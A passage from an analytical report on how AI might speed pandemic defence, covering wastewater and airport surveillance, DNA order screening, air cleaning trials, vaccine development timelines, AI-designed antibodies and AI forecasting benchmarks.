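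Testing for unknown pathogens wouldn't have to cost that much. Houston's wastewater programme does metagenomic tests for as little as $500 a sample. Adalja and colleagues calculate that testing two samples a week would cost about $52,000 a year for one sewer system and $52 million for a thousand. The $52 million is about three quarters of the 2027 request, and it assumes that other cities can match Houston's price.

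Testing at airports may detect diseases from abroad earlier. A CDC programme has taken nasal samples from more than a million volunteers arriving in the United States and tested over 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. CDC (2026) says the programme reported a new influenza variant seven days before any other public report.

IFP wants to extend this with metagenomic sequencing. It estimates that sequencing nasal swabs at 20 airports would cost $44 million a year and detect a new respiratory disease before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had it. Sequencing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04 per cent of travellers were infected. By the earlier formula, detection at the first threshold would come about four days sooner than at the second. Both thresholds come from simulations and apply to travellers, who may catch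 a disease well before or after everyone else.

In its 2027 budget request, the CDC proposes a similar system called Biothreat Radar, which would include metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. Blueprint Biosecurity lists Britain's mSCAPE and the EU Wastewater Observatory among comparable efforts.

### From an alarm to a decision

In 2025 a contractor testing American wastewater found fragments of the Covid virus's spike protein alongside what looked like artificial sequences. The contractor couldn't rule out a malicious cause. Its report, which was full of jargon and unlabelled diagrams, reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to establish that the sequences had contaminated the sample in the laboratory.

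The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) attributes the delay to the lack of an agreed way to assess such a finding, pass it on or describe how worrying it is. Officials have no standard for how strong a signal must be before they act, or for who may act on it. If the threat had been real and had doubled every three days, it would have grown fourfold during a six-day investigation.

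Interpreting a detection also takes local knowledge. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because it lives in the soil there, while Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. In 2024, several sites detected H5 influenza and began costly investigations. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles, not from human infections. AI could gather this kind of context in minutes, but an official still has to decide whether to close an airport based on it.

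False alarms make it harder to decide how to respond to the next alert. They were part of the reason that BioWatch, an American system for detecting airborne biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials. PulseNet, which traces food poisoning, did much better when it adopted genetic sequencing. It introduced the technology in stages, with shared methods and trained local staff, and the Johns Hopkins Center credits it with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses. PulseNet's job was easier, though, because it looks for bacteria already known to be dangerous.

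### Screening orders for DNA

Screening can look for dangerous sequences in DNA orders as well as in sewage. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. This may stop an attack before anyone falls ill, but only if attackers can't buy from a company that doesn't check. Recommendations published by The Republic of Agora (2026) would therefore require every institution subject to American laws, regulations or funding to buy from companies that screen both orders and customers.

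AI strains this defence in two ways. It gives more people the knowledge to misuse what they buy. In SecureBio's own tests, the leading models now outscore every human expert the group has tried, even though each expert was tested in their own speciality. AI that designs biological sequences could also produce something harmful that isn't on any list. The same kind of AI could help improve the screening by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does, as well as checking what it resembles, so that the company wouldn't need a complete list of dangers.

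Cutting false alarms would help too. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the screening wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders. If AI lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, they would have about 1,000 and could look at each more carefully.

### Cleaning the air

Filters, ventilation and germicidal light work without anyone identifying the disease. A filter traps particles that carry viruses, ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and ultraviolet light damages viruses so they can't infect. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually point them at the ceiling. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength and penetrates skin much less, so lamps that emit it could treat the air people are breathing.

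In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the number of air changes an hour. Raising the rate from one to four would cut the amount to a quarter. The CDC recommends five air changes an hour, so a fourfold cut is physically realistic in a stuffy room. Cutting infections fourfold is harder, because people also catch diseases at close range and in other rooms.

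Trials in care homes have been disappointing. British researchers compared 48 homes that had portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, with 47 that didn't, and found no evidence of fewer winter respiratory infections. But CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* quotes several air-quality experts who thought the trial had hardly tested the effect of clean air. Two of them calculated that the units supplied only one or two air changes an hour. Staff mostly ran them on the lowest setting because of the noise, and a home needed to run its filters only 20 per cent of the time to count as compliant.

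Those details could explain the result. Suppose a room has one air change an hour and a filter adds 1.5. While the filter runs, the virus in the air falls to 40 per cent of its former level. If it runs for only a fifth of the day, the average falls to 88 per cent. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, defended the trial as a realistic estimate of what filters achieve in ordinary care homes. The filters might work well and still do little good if people turn them off, so he and his critics can both be right.

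An Australian trial tested ultraviolet lamps aimed at the ceilings of common areas in aged care homes. Residents had 3.81 infections per zone in six weeks with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, according to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025). The researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of this 9 per cent reduction. A later analysis of the whole study found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, emphasise this second result and call the reduction significant, but it deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers chose the analysis afterwards. The lamps couldn't clean the air in bedrooms.

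Neither trial used far-UVC. In *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, Nix, Meeker and colleagues describe a planned randomized trial of far-UVC in long-term care homes. The trial should provide much better evidence than laboratory measurements of virus.

### Buterin's 18-fold estimate

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* combines clean air with two other measures. He suggests that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together they give

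*4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18*

He claims that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1. Textbooks usually put measles at 12 to 18 in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring it to between 0.67 and 1. The arithmetic only just supports his claim, because at the top of that range a measles outbreak would neither grow nor shrink.

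The estimate assumes that each measure works nearly everywhere. If clean air cuts spread fourfold in the places where half of infections happen and has no effect elsewhere, overall spread falls to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of its former level, which is only a 1.6-fold cut.

The threefold cut from testing is similarly limited, because it depends on people learning of an infection before they pass it on and then staying at home. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fails because 60 per cent of people follow basic precautions such as isolating after a positive test. If 60 per cent isolated perfectly from the moment they became infected and the others changed nothing, spread would fall 2.5-fold. If those who isolated learned of their infection only halfway through their infectious period, it would fall about 1.4-fold.

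Buterin offers his three factors as rough guesses, not trial results. The last one depends on medicines working against diseases nobody has seen, and without it the total is 12. The table applies some weaker assumptions to a disease with a reproduction number of 15, like measles, and to one with a reproduction number of 3, roughly that of the original Covid virus.

| Assumptions | Air × testing × immunity | Total cut | Measles-like | Covid-like |
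|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's | 4 × 3 × 1.5 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clean air where half of infections happen | 1.6 × 3 × 1.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Also, 60% isolate and no immune boost | 1.6 × 2.5 × 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Air as in the Australian trial, late test results | 1.1 × 1.4 × 1 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 1.9 |

The last row crudely treats the trial's 9 per cent as a cut in spread. Still, the table suggests that Buterin's test was harder than necessary. Much weaker defences would fail against measles but could stop something like the original Covid. The trials so far don't show that buildings can achieve even the 1.6-fold cut from cleaner air, but they don't rule it out, because none tested well-run equipment throughout a building.

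### Installation

AI can calculate how much clean air a classroom needs, choose where to put the lamps, and use a sensor to detect when someone has switched off a filter. It can't yet install the equipment. If a city has 40,000 rooms to equip and enough electricians for 1,000 a month, the work takes 40 months, however quickly AI draws up the plans. Buterin expected AI to handle installation by 2030, but he was assuming the robots and factories of *AI 2027*. A programme that begins with today's AI needs electricians to install the equipment and people willing to tolerate the noise.

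A city can start cleaning its air before any alarm, and even partial progress would make later alarms more useful. Suppose each infected person infects three others, five days later on average. Cases then double about every three days. If cleaner air halves the number to 1.5, cases double about every eight and a half days. A test ten times as sensitive would then give officials four weeks' extra warning instead of ten days, and the outbreak would grow by about 60 per cent during a six-day investigation instead of nearly quadrupling.

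## Vaccines and antivirals, and the steps AI can shorten

Cleaner air can slow an outbreak, but ending one usually takes a medical countermeasure: a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test that people use against the disease. Getting a vaccine to the public involves seven steps:

1. Design. Researchers choose an antigen, the part of the virus that the vaccine will teach the immune system to recognise.
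2. Laboratory tests. They check that the antigen keeps its shape and that antibodies attach to it.
3. Animal tests. They look for an immune response and for harmful effects.
4. Human trials. Phase I checks safety in a few dozen volunteers, and Phase II compares doses in a few hundred. In Phase III, tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill.
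5. Approval. A regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
6. Manufacture. Factories go from a small batch for the trials to hundreds of millions of doses.
7. Delivery. The doses reach clinics, and people agree to take them.

### One vaccine in 342 days

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and American government researchers had settled the design of a vaccine, mRNA-1273, according to a company statement in Pharma's Almanac (2020). The vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make the antigen. The United States authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. The table uses dates from that statement and from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

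| Period in 2020 | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | Design | 2 |
| 13 January to 24 February | Making, testing and shipping the first batch | 42 |
| 24 February to 16 March | Preparing to vaccinate the first volunteer | 21 |
| 16 March to 27 July | Phase I and Phase II trials | 133 |
| 27 July to 18 December | Phase III trial and emergency authorisation | 144 |

Design took less than 1 per cent of the time, while human trials and authorisation took about 80 per cent. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The table has no row for animal tests because Moderna already had animal data from its work on other viruses and could start human trials without waiting for new results.

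Designing the vaccine in two days also depended on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, which had taught researchers which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes such existing knowledge and technology as a key reason the Covid vaccines were developed so quickly. Design could take far longer for an unfamiliar kind of virus. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after decades of research. In such cases, AI might save much more than two days.

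### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much it helps to speed up one part of a project. If the whole project takes time T, and AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the new time is

*T × ((1 − s) + s/k)*

Suppose a vaccine takes 330 days, close to the fastest time in 2020, and AI makes 10 per cent of the work ten times faster. The vaccine would then take 330 × (0.9 + 0.01), or about 300 days, saving about 30 days. An AI that did the same 10 per cent instantly would save only three more days. But halving the time for half of the work would save about 82 days.

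The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In 2020 companies ran many steps at once. In that case, a faster animal test saves no time if the factory still needs another month to make the first batch.

In 2020, Pfizer used AI to check and clean the data from its Phase III Covid vaccine trial, and had a final version 22 hours after the last entries. That job normally takes three to six weeks. Vaccine developers also cut idle time, such as waiting for a committee to meet. CEPI estimates that such gaps take up about 12 months of ordinary vaccine development, and that Covid developers reduced them to less than three weeks. They did this largely by removing layers of management and letting expert teams decide on incomplete data, neither of which requires AI.

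### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI wants a vaccine to be ready for its first authorisation, and for manufacture at scale, within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic pathogen. This goal, the 100 Days Mission, has the support of the G7 and G20 governments. It is only possible if people do much of the work before the outbreak:

- Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for representative viruses. CEPI expects the next pandemic virus to come from one of about 25 families that already infect people. If researchers have a good prototype for a close relative, they might adapt it in two days.
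- Hospitals and laboratories around the world would agree on trial procedures and keep trained staff.
- Scientists would identify early signs in the blood that a vaccine is working.
- Manufacturers would keep factories "warm", with staff and equipment ready to switch to a new vaccine.

Once an outbreak began, developers would spend about 30 days adapting the vaccine and making the first doses, 60 days testing it in people and 10 days obtaining authorisation. CEPI calculates that developing a vaccine using the best practices of 2020 in combination would take about 250 days if regulators still waited for Phase III results. Much of the reduction from 250 days to 100 therefore comes from authorising the vaccine for people at high risk before anyone has shown that it prevents illness, with large trials continuing afterwards.

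A Covid vaccine developed in 100 days could have arrived in April 2020, according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders. The world had recorded 2.3 million cases at that point and over 68 million by 8 December. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* cites modelling that CEPI commissioned from Imperial College London, which suggests that a vaccine in 100 days might have saved more than eight million lives.

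A hundred days may still be too slow for a fast-spreading virus. Suppose 100 people are infected when the hundred days begin. If infections double every eight and a half days, as in the earlier example with cleaner air, about 350,000 people will have been infected by the end. If they double every three days, nearly everyone the virus can infect will have caught it well before the end. Even a fast vaccine therefore needs physical barriers to slow the outbreak and early warning so that work on the vaccine starts sooner.

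The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged in January that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Spending on research into tests, treatments and vaccines had fallen again, and regulators and trial networks had made little recent progress in preparing.

### What AI has designed

An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as the part of a virus that enters human cells. Companies have traditionally found antibody drugs by immunising mice or searching through billions of synthetic antibodies (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Robot arms create an antibody*). AI can now propose an antibody from scratch. Researchers count a design as a "hit" if it attaches to its target in a laboratory test.

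*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate (2025)*, by Chai Discovery, reports a hit rate of 16 per cent for the company's model Chai-2. The company asked the model for at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and went from design to laboratory result in less than two weeks. Chai Discovery puts the usual hit rate below 0.1 per cent, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Chai Discovery Unveils Chai-2 Breakthrough, Achieving Fully De Novo Antibody Design* (2025).

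But only about half of the targets produced any hit. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of being a hit, 20 designs would give at least one hit about 97 per cent of the time, so the hits must be concentrated on easier targets. In an outbreak, researchers need an antibody against one particular virus, so the share of targets with a hit is more useful than the hit rate per design. Chai-2's result is still a major improvement, because 20 designs are cheap to test and researchers can try several places on the same virus.

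Other hit rates are harder to compare. ByteDance's *SeedProteo (2025)* reports 70 to 80 per cent for proteins designed to attach to a target, but on only two targets. In *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design (2026)*, a computer predicts which designs will attach, and the hit rate for the same 21,784 designs is either 33 or 19 per cent, depending on the scoring rule. The team later tested four promising proteins individually in the laboratory, and all four attached strongly.

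Laboratory results can also improve the next set of designs. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery (2026)*, AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that fold and attach to a target. For a human muscle protein, the hit rate was 10.2 per cent in the first round and 3.7 per cent in the second, when the researchers removed designs that stuck to the test materials instead of the protein. It rose to 33.5 per cent in the third. The agents also got better tools after the first round, so the laboratory feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a team that can run a test every week will learn much faster than one that waits a month for each result.

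To become a medicine, an antibody that binds to a virus must also stop the virus infecting cells, last long enough in the body and leave healthy tissue alone. Some antibodies that AI helped to create have reached human trials, but many are for other kinds of disease. BiopharmaTrend reports that Absci has begun a Phase I trial of one for inflammatory bowel disease. According to This Life Mag's *AI-Designed Antibodies Are Racing Toward Clinical Trials* (2026), Generate:Biomedicines is testing another, which AI improved but didn't design from scratch, in a Phase III trial of about 1,600 people with severe asthma. Companies can recruit and sell to asthma patients every year, but nobody knows when patients with a new virus will appear.

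The evidence is weaker for conventional antiviral drugs. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat describes few candidates in mid-stage testing, and funding for treatments has fallen more steeply than funding for tests or vaccines. In 2025 the United States closed its Antiviral Drug Discovery centres. AI can propose more molecules, but people still have to make them and run the trials. AI may save more time by finding existing drugs that work against a new virus, because doctors already know a lot about the safety of those drugs.

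### Broad protection and rapid response

People can prepare a broad vaccine against a group of viruses in advance, or make a specific one quickly once a new virus appears. AI helps with different steps in each case.

The best example of a broad vaccine is pEVAC-PS, from researchers at the University of Cambridge and their company DIOSynVax. They used machine learning to design an antigen with features common to all known sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and Covid, based on their genetic sequences. Cambridge says this is the first vaccine in human trials whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. In a Phase I trial of 39 healthy adults, the researchers saw no significant side effects, and the volunteers had immune responses to SARS, Covid and related bat viruses.

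*Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics* (Lutton, 2026) describes the immune responses as modest. The volunteers had already had Covid vaccines, which makes it harder to tell what the new vaccine contributed. The university quotes the lead scientist, Jonathan Heeney, as saying that his team has made vaccine development "future proof", but that claim is premature. Only a Phase II trial can show whether the vaccine produces strong responses in a wider range of people.

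The trial was also slow. ISRCTN's public record, *A phase I safety, immunogenicity and dose escalation study*, lists it as running from May 2020 to September 2024, and the results came out in June 2026. The first months must have been preparation, since hardly anyone had received a Covid vaccine in May 2020. Even so, the trial took years with only 39 people, and designing the antigen faster would have made little difference.

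Slow trials matter less for a broad vaccine if researchers finish them before an outbreak. AI could also contribute the most to this kind of vaccine, because the difficult part is designing an antigen that works against thousands of variants. But nobody can run a Phase III trial against a virus that doesn't exist yet, so some uncertainty about whether the vaccine works will remain until the virus appears. A vaccine against sarbecoviruses also wouldn't help against influenza, or against any other virus that an attacker chose because no vaccine covered it.

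Designing a vaccine is often the easy part of a rapid response. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* argues that until a universal influenza vaccine exists, it may be more practical to develop platforms, reusable methods of making vaccines in which only the antigen changes. With these platforms, AI could help most by organising trials, checking data and preparing documents for regulators. Antibody design could also help, because an injected antibody starts working almost at once, while a vaccine usually takes two or three weeks to produce a full immune response.

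### Shortening the trials

A Phase III vaccine trial lasts until enough participants have fallen ill. Suppose researchers need 150 cases in a placebo group of 15,000, and 0.2 per cent of that group falls ill each month. That is 30 cases a month, so the trial takes five months. Where the disease is four times as common, it would take a little over five weeks. AstraZeneca chose South Africa and Brazil for its Covid trials partly because it predicted more cases there. Better forecasts of where cases will rise are therefore one way AI could shorten a trial without weakening the evidence.

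Standing trial networks would also save time without reducing the evidence. Pfizer's existing partnership with ICON, a company that runs trials worldwide, helped it enrol 30,000 people within 54 days. CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* describes plans for African research centres that would stay open between outbreaks. Such centres need enough routine work to keep their staff, and several developers may compete for the same sites in an emergency.

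Surrogate endpoints could save more time. These are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. For example, researchers could measure the level of certain antibodies in the blood within weeks of vaccination, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. This works if they already know what level protects people, but for a new virus they may not. CEPI points out that even variants of the Covid virus differed in how well they escaped existing immunity.

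Simulation is further from replacing trials. Computer models might predict whether an antigen will be toxic, or estimate what would have happened to vaccinated volunteers without the vaccine, so that fewer people need a placebo. CEPI says the computing is relatively mature, but gaps in our knowledge of the immune system limit what it can predict. Faster computers or better AI can't fill those gaps without new experiments. Simulating a placebo group is also harder in an epidemic, because people's chance of infection can change from week to week.

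Researchers could also deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to be infected naturally. But they would first need to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and with a new disease they might have no treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill.

### What regulators have accepted

In 2020 regulators sped up their reviews. Britain's regulator examined Pfizer's data as they arrived, and authorities approved the first Covid vaccines less than a month after the companies applied, compared with about a year for earlier vaccines. But the authorities that the World Health Organization considers stringent, including those in the United States and Britain, waited for Phase III evidence that the vaccines worked. Russia and China authorised vaccines that summer based on safety and immune-response data alone. CEPI says this caused no evident harm, though a good outcome with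 a few vaccines doesn't show that the next one would be safe.

Regulators sometimes accept an immune measurement as a surrogate endpoint. They approve updated influenza vaccines every year without a new Phase III trial, and the FDA agreed in advance to an immune measurement for a chikungunya vaccine. This suggests that they might accept one for a close relative of a familiar virus, but would be much more cautious about an unfamiliar virus. CEPI wants regulators to agree in advance on emergency rules for different kinds of outbreak, though it admits that no set of rules could cover every case and that few agencies have enough staff to work continuously with many developers.

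### Why safety takes time

Critics of faster trials are right that some evidence about safety can't arrive early, but some depends on the number of volunteers rather than the length of the trial. If *n* people take a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in *n*. That is about 1 in 13 for the 39 volunteers who took pEVAC-PS, and 1 in 5,000 for a trial of 15,000 people. Developers can lower this limit quickly by enrolling more volunteers. But a 60-day trial won't detect a side effect that appears six months after vaccination, however many people enroll.

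Some vaccines can also make a later infection worse. Researchers can see this directly only when vaccinated people catch the disease, so a trial that measures antibodies for a few weeks could miss it. NIH's *Peer-reviewed report on Moderna COVID-19 vaccine publishes* says that Moderna's Phase III trial found no sign of this problem and that the vaccine prevented 94.1 per cent of symptomatic cases, two results that required some participants to become infected.

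Waiting is dangerous too, and the balance of risks differs between groups. Suppose a vaccine might seriously harm as many as 1 person in 5,000. If 10 per cent of older people will catch the disease in the next few months, and 5 per cent of those will die, an unvaccinated older person has a 1 in 200 chance of dying, which is 25 times the vaccine's worst plausible risk. If young adults are just as likely to catch the disease but it kills only 1 in 10,000 of those infected, their risk of dying is 1 in 100,000, and the vaccine might be up to 20 times as dangerous as waiting.

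This is a good reason to vaccinate those at highest risk first and continue the trials while others wait, as CEPI plans. AI could help by scanning medical records for early signs of harm as the vaccine reaches more people. But it will do little good if people don't trust a vaccine that reached them in 100 days, and a safety scandal could make them refuse the next one too.

### Making and delivering the doses

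Even the first small batch of a vaccine takes time to make and test. Moderna finished its first doses on 7 February 2020, 25 days after settling the design, then took another 17 days to test and ship them. Sterility and purity tests protect volunteers, so a company can't simply skip them. PDA Letter reports that in 2023 CEPI invited proposals for producing trial doses faster.

CEPI expects manufacturing capacity to be the main limit once a vaccine is first authorised. In 2022, Moderna agreed with Kenya's government to build a factory that could make up to 500 million doses a year. Sixteen such factories would need a full year to make one dose for each of the world's eight billion people. CEPI also describes portable "mRNA printers" that can make more than 100,000 doses in a few weeks. A country of 60 million people would need about 600 such batches to give everyone one dose. If each batch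 takes three weeks, 100 printers would need 18 weeks, nearly a month longer than the 100 Days Mission.

AI might increase a factory's output or detect that a batch is going wrong, but it can't replace missing raw materials or trained staff. The most useful preparation is to build spare capacity and keep it in working order between pandemics, which requires someone to pay for factories that may stand partly idle.

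A finished vaccine protects people only once they get it. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, had delivered more than 1.84 billion doses to 146 countries by late 2022. But it initially lacked the money to reserve doses, and some countries banned vaccine exports, so poorer countries waited longest. An AI could have calculated a better distribution in minutes, but governments would still have had to allow the exports.

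## Forecasting, government decisions and crisis response

Governments that banned vaccine exports during the Covid pandemic knew that other countries were short of doses, so better information alone would probably not have changed their decision. An organisation's institutional capacity, its ability to deal with a danger, has four parts:

1. Noticing that something is happening or is likely to happen.
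2. Judging how serious it is and what each possible response would achieve.
3. Deciding on a response, which requires someone with the authority to choose it.
4. Acting, or carrying out the decision.

In the 2025 wastewater scare, a contractor noticed strange sequences, but experts took several days to judge them, and nobody had settled who should decide what to do. AI now helps a great deal with noticing and somewhat with judging. There is much less evidence that it helps with deciding and acting, although premises 4 and 5 depend mostly on those two.

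### Forecasting contests

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people whose predictions have been unusually accurate. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant, and combines forecasts from several models.

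The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is racing people who "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its complaint is fair. The institute planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

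Dominus (2026) found another problem with ForecastBench. Its market questions include the current market price, so anyone who copies the price will score well. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of how well an AI would forecast where no market exists, which is the case for most of what a health ministry wants to know.

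The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots score

*100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

If the professionals gave the event a 60 per cent chance and the bots gave it 49 per cent, the bots would score about −20, close to their average in the second quarter of 2025. If the bots gave it 59.8 per cent, they would score about −0.3. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their average that summer was −0.26. This difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though four professionals still beat every individual bot.

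On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

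The price of AI forecasts may matter more to governments than their ranking. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, a ministry could update 500 forecasts for $2,500. AI can also read sources that officials don't have time to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

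### Rare and unprecedented events

Success in these contests doesn't guarantee accuracy in an emergency. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of things that grow ever faster but may suddenly stop.

Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of a new disease, and cases double every three days. At that rate, there would be about a million cases after 30 days. But people may start to avoid one another, and the outbreak may level off at 50,000. A good forecaster would treat a million as possible but unlikely. In the study, the more capable models raised their highest estimates to follow the growth, while their lowest estimates hardly moved. This happened with simulated epidemics and with real data on Covid, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

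Ordinary tests can miss large forecasting errors. If forecasts are scored only on whether cases will pass 10,000, a model that predicts 50,000 and one that predicts a million will both score well if they do. A ministry deciding how many field hospitals to build needs to know which forecast is right. Overestimating an outbreak may be safer than underestimating it, but officials who respond to several exaggerated forecasts may ignore the next one.

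Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, which may work badly when a technology keeps doing things for the first time. Some experts see less of a problem because AI's abilities tend to improve together, so what look like many separate mistakes may be the same mistake repeated.

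This weakness is especially unfortunate for hardening, because a government choosing between a two-year repair programme and a ten-year one needs to know how soon attackers will have much stronger AI. It also needs forecasts that reach years ahead, while the Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over longer periods, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

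More information doesn't always improve a model's forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave models recent news and found that their accuracy improved in some subjects but fell in others. The models sometimes put too much weight on rumours or the latest events, both of which are plentiful in the first days of a crisis. Those models are now old, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

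### From a forecast to a choice

Officials usually need to know what will happen if they do something, such as how many infections there will be next month if a city closes its schools. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

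Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Cities tend to close schools when infections are already rising, so the forecast may be higher with closures even if they prevent some infections. The ministry needs a causal forecast, which compares the same city with and without the closure. An AI could approximate one by holding other facts about the city constant. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to consider but not for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

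Testing causal forecasts is difficult because nobody can rerun history. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. They can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Predicting the game is easier than predicting the world, but the tests may show how much less accurate AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

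*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) is more encouraging. It considers questions such as how much a cash payment would raise school attendance, and concludes that AI forecasts can be a useful starting estimate. A randomized trial would give a better answer, but officials often have to decide without one. An AI forecast is then useful if it is more accurate than what people would otherwise have guessed.

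### People working with AI

AI often improves individuals' judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 people an AI assistant for forecasting. They were about a quarter more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant didn't supply numerical predictions. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, cites evidence that people forecast better with AI than alone.

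But AI doesn't necessarily help everyone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) cites earlier studies with conflicting results on whether AI mostly helps beginners or experienced people, and others in which people using AI did worse than the AI alone. Its pilot measured forecasts against a real-money market because fluent AI writing can sway expert graders. The participants' own abilities predicted success better than the model's test scores did. Some groups were small, and the author treats the pilot as preparation for a larger trial.

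*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work finding that AI can also make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose nine officials estimate how many hospital beds a city will need, and each is typically off by 90. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only 90 ÷ √9 = 30. If they instead all consult the same AI and each is off by 50 in the same direction, their average is also off by 50, even though every official has improved. Officials can partly avoid this by writing down their own estimates before they see the AI's.

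A better forecast may not lead to a better result, either. The same paper describes a bakery where AI predicted the next day's sales more accurately and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Similarly, a ministry might use more accurate forecasts of mask demand to avoid overbuying, then have no spares when one is wrong.

There is some evidence that AI can help people deliberate. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It read participants' opinions on a political question and wrote a statement the group might support. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Such a mediator could help a citizens' panel agree on, say, when to close schools in an epidemic, but it is much less clear that it would help two ministries that both want control of the budget.

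### AI in government offices

British trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant suggest that saving staff time may not make an organisation more productive. The Government Digital Service gave the assistant to 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a working day. Staff in a smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade, at about the same time, also reported saving time, but the department found no robust evidence that this had made it more productive.

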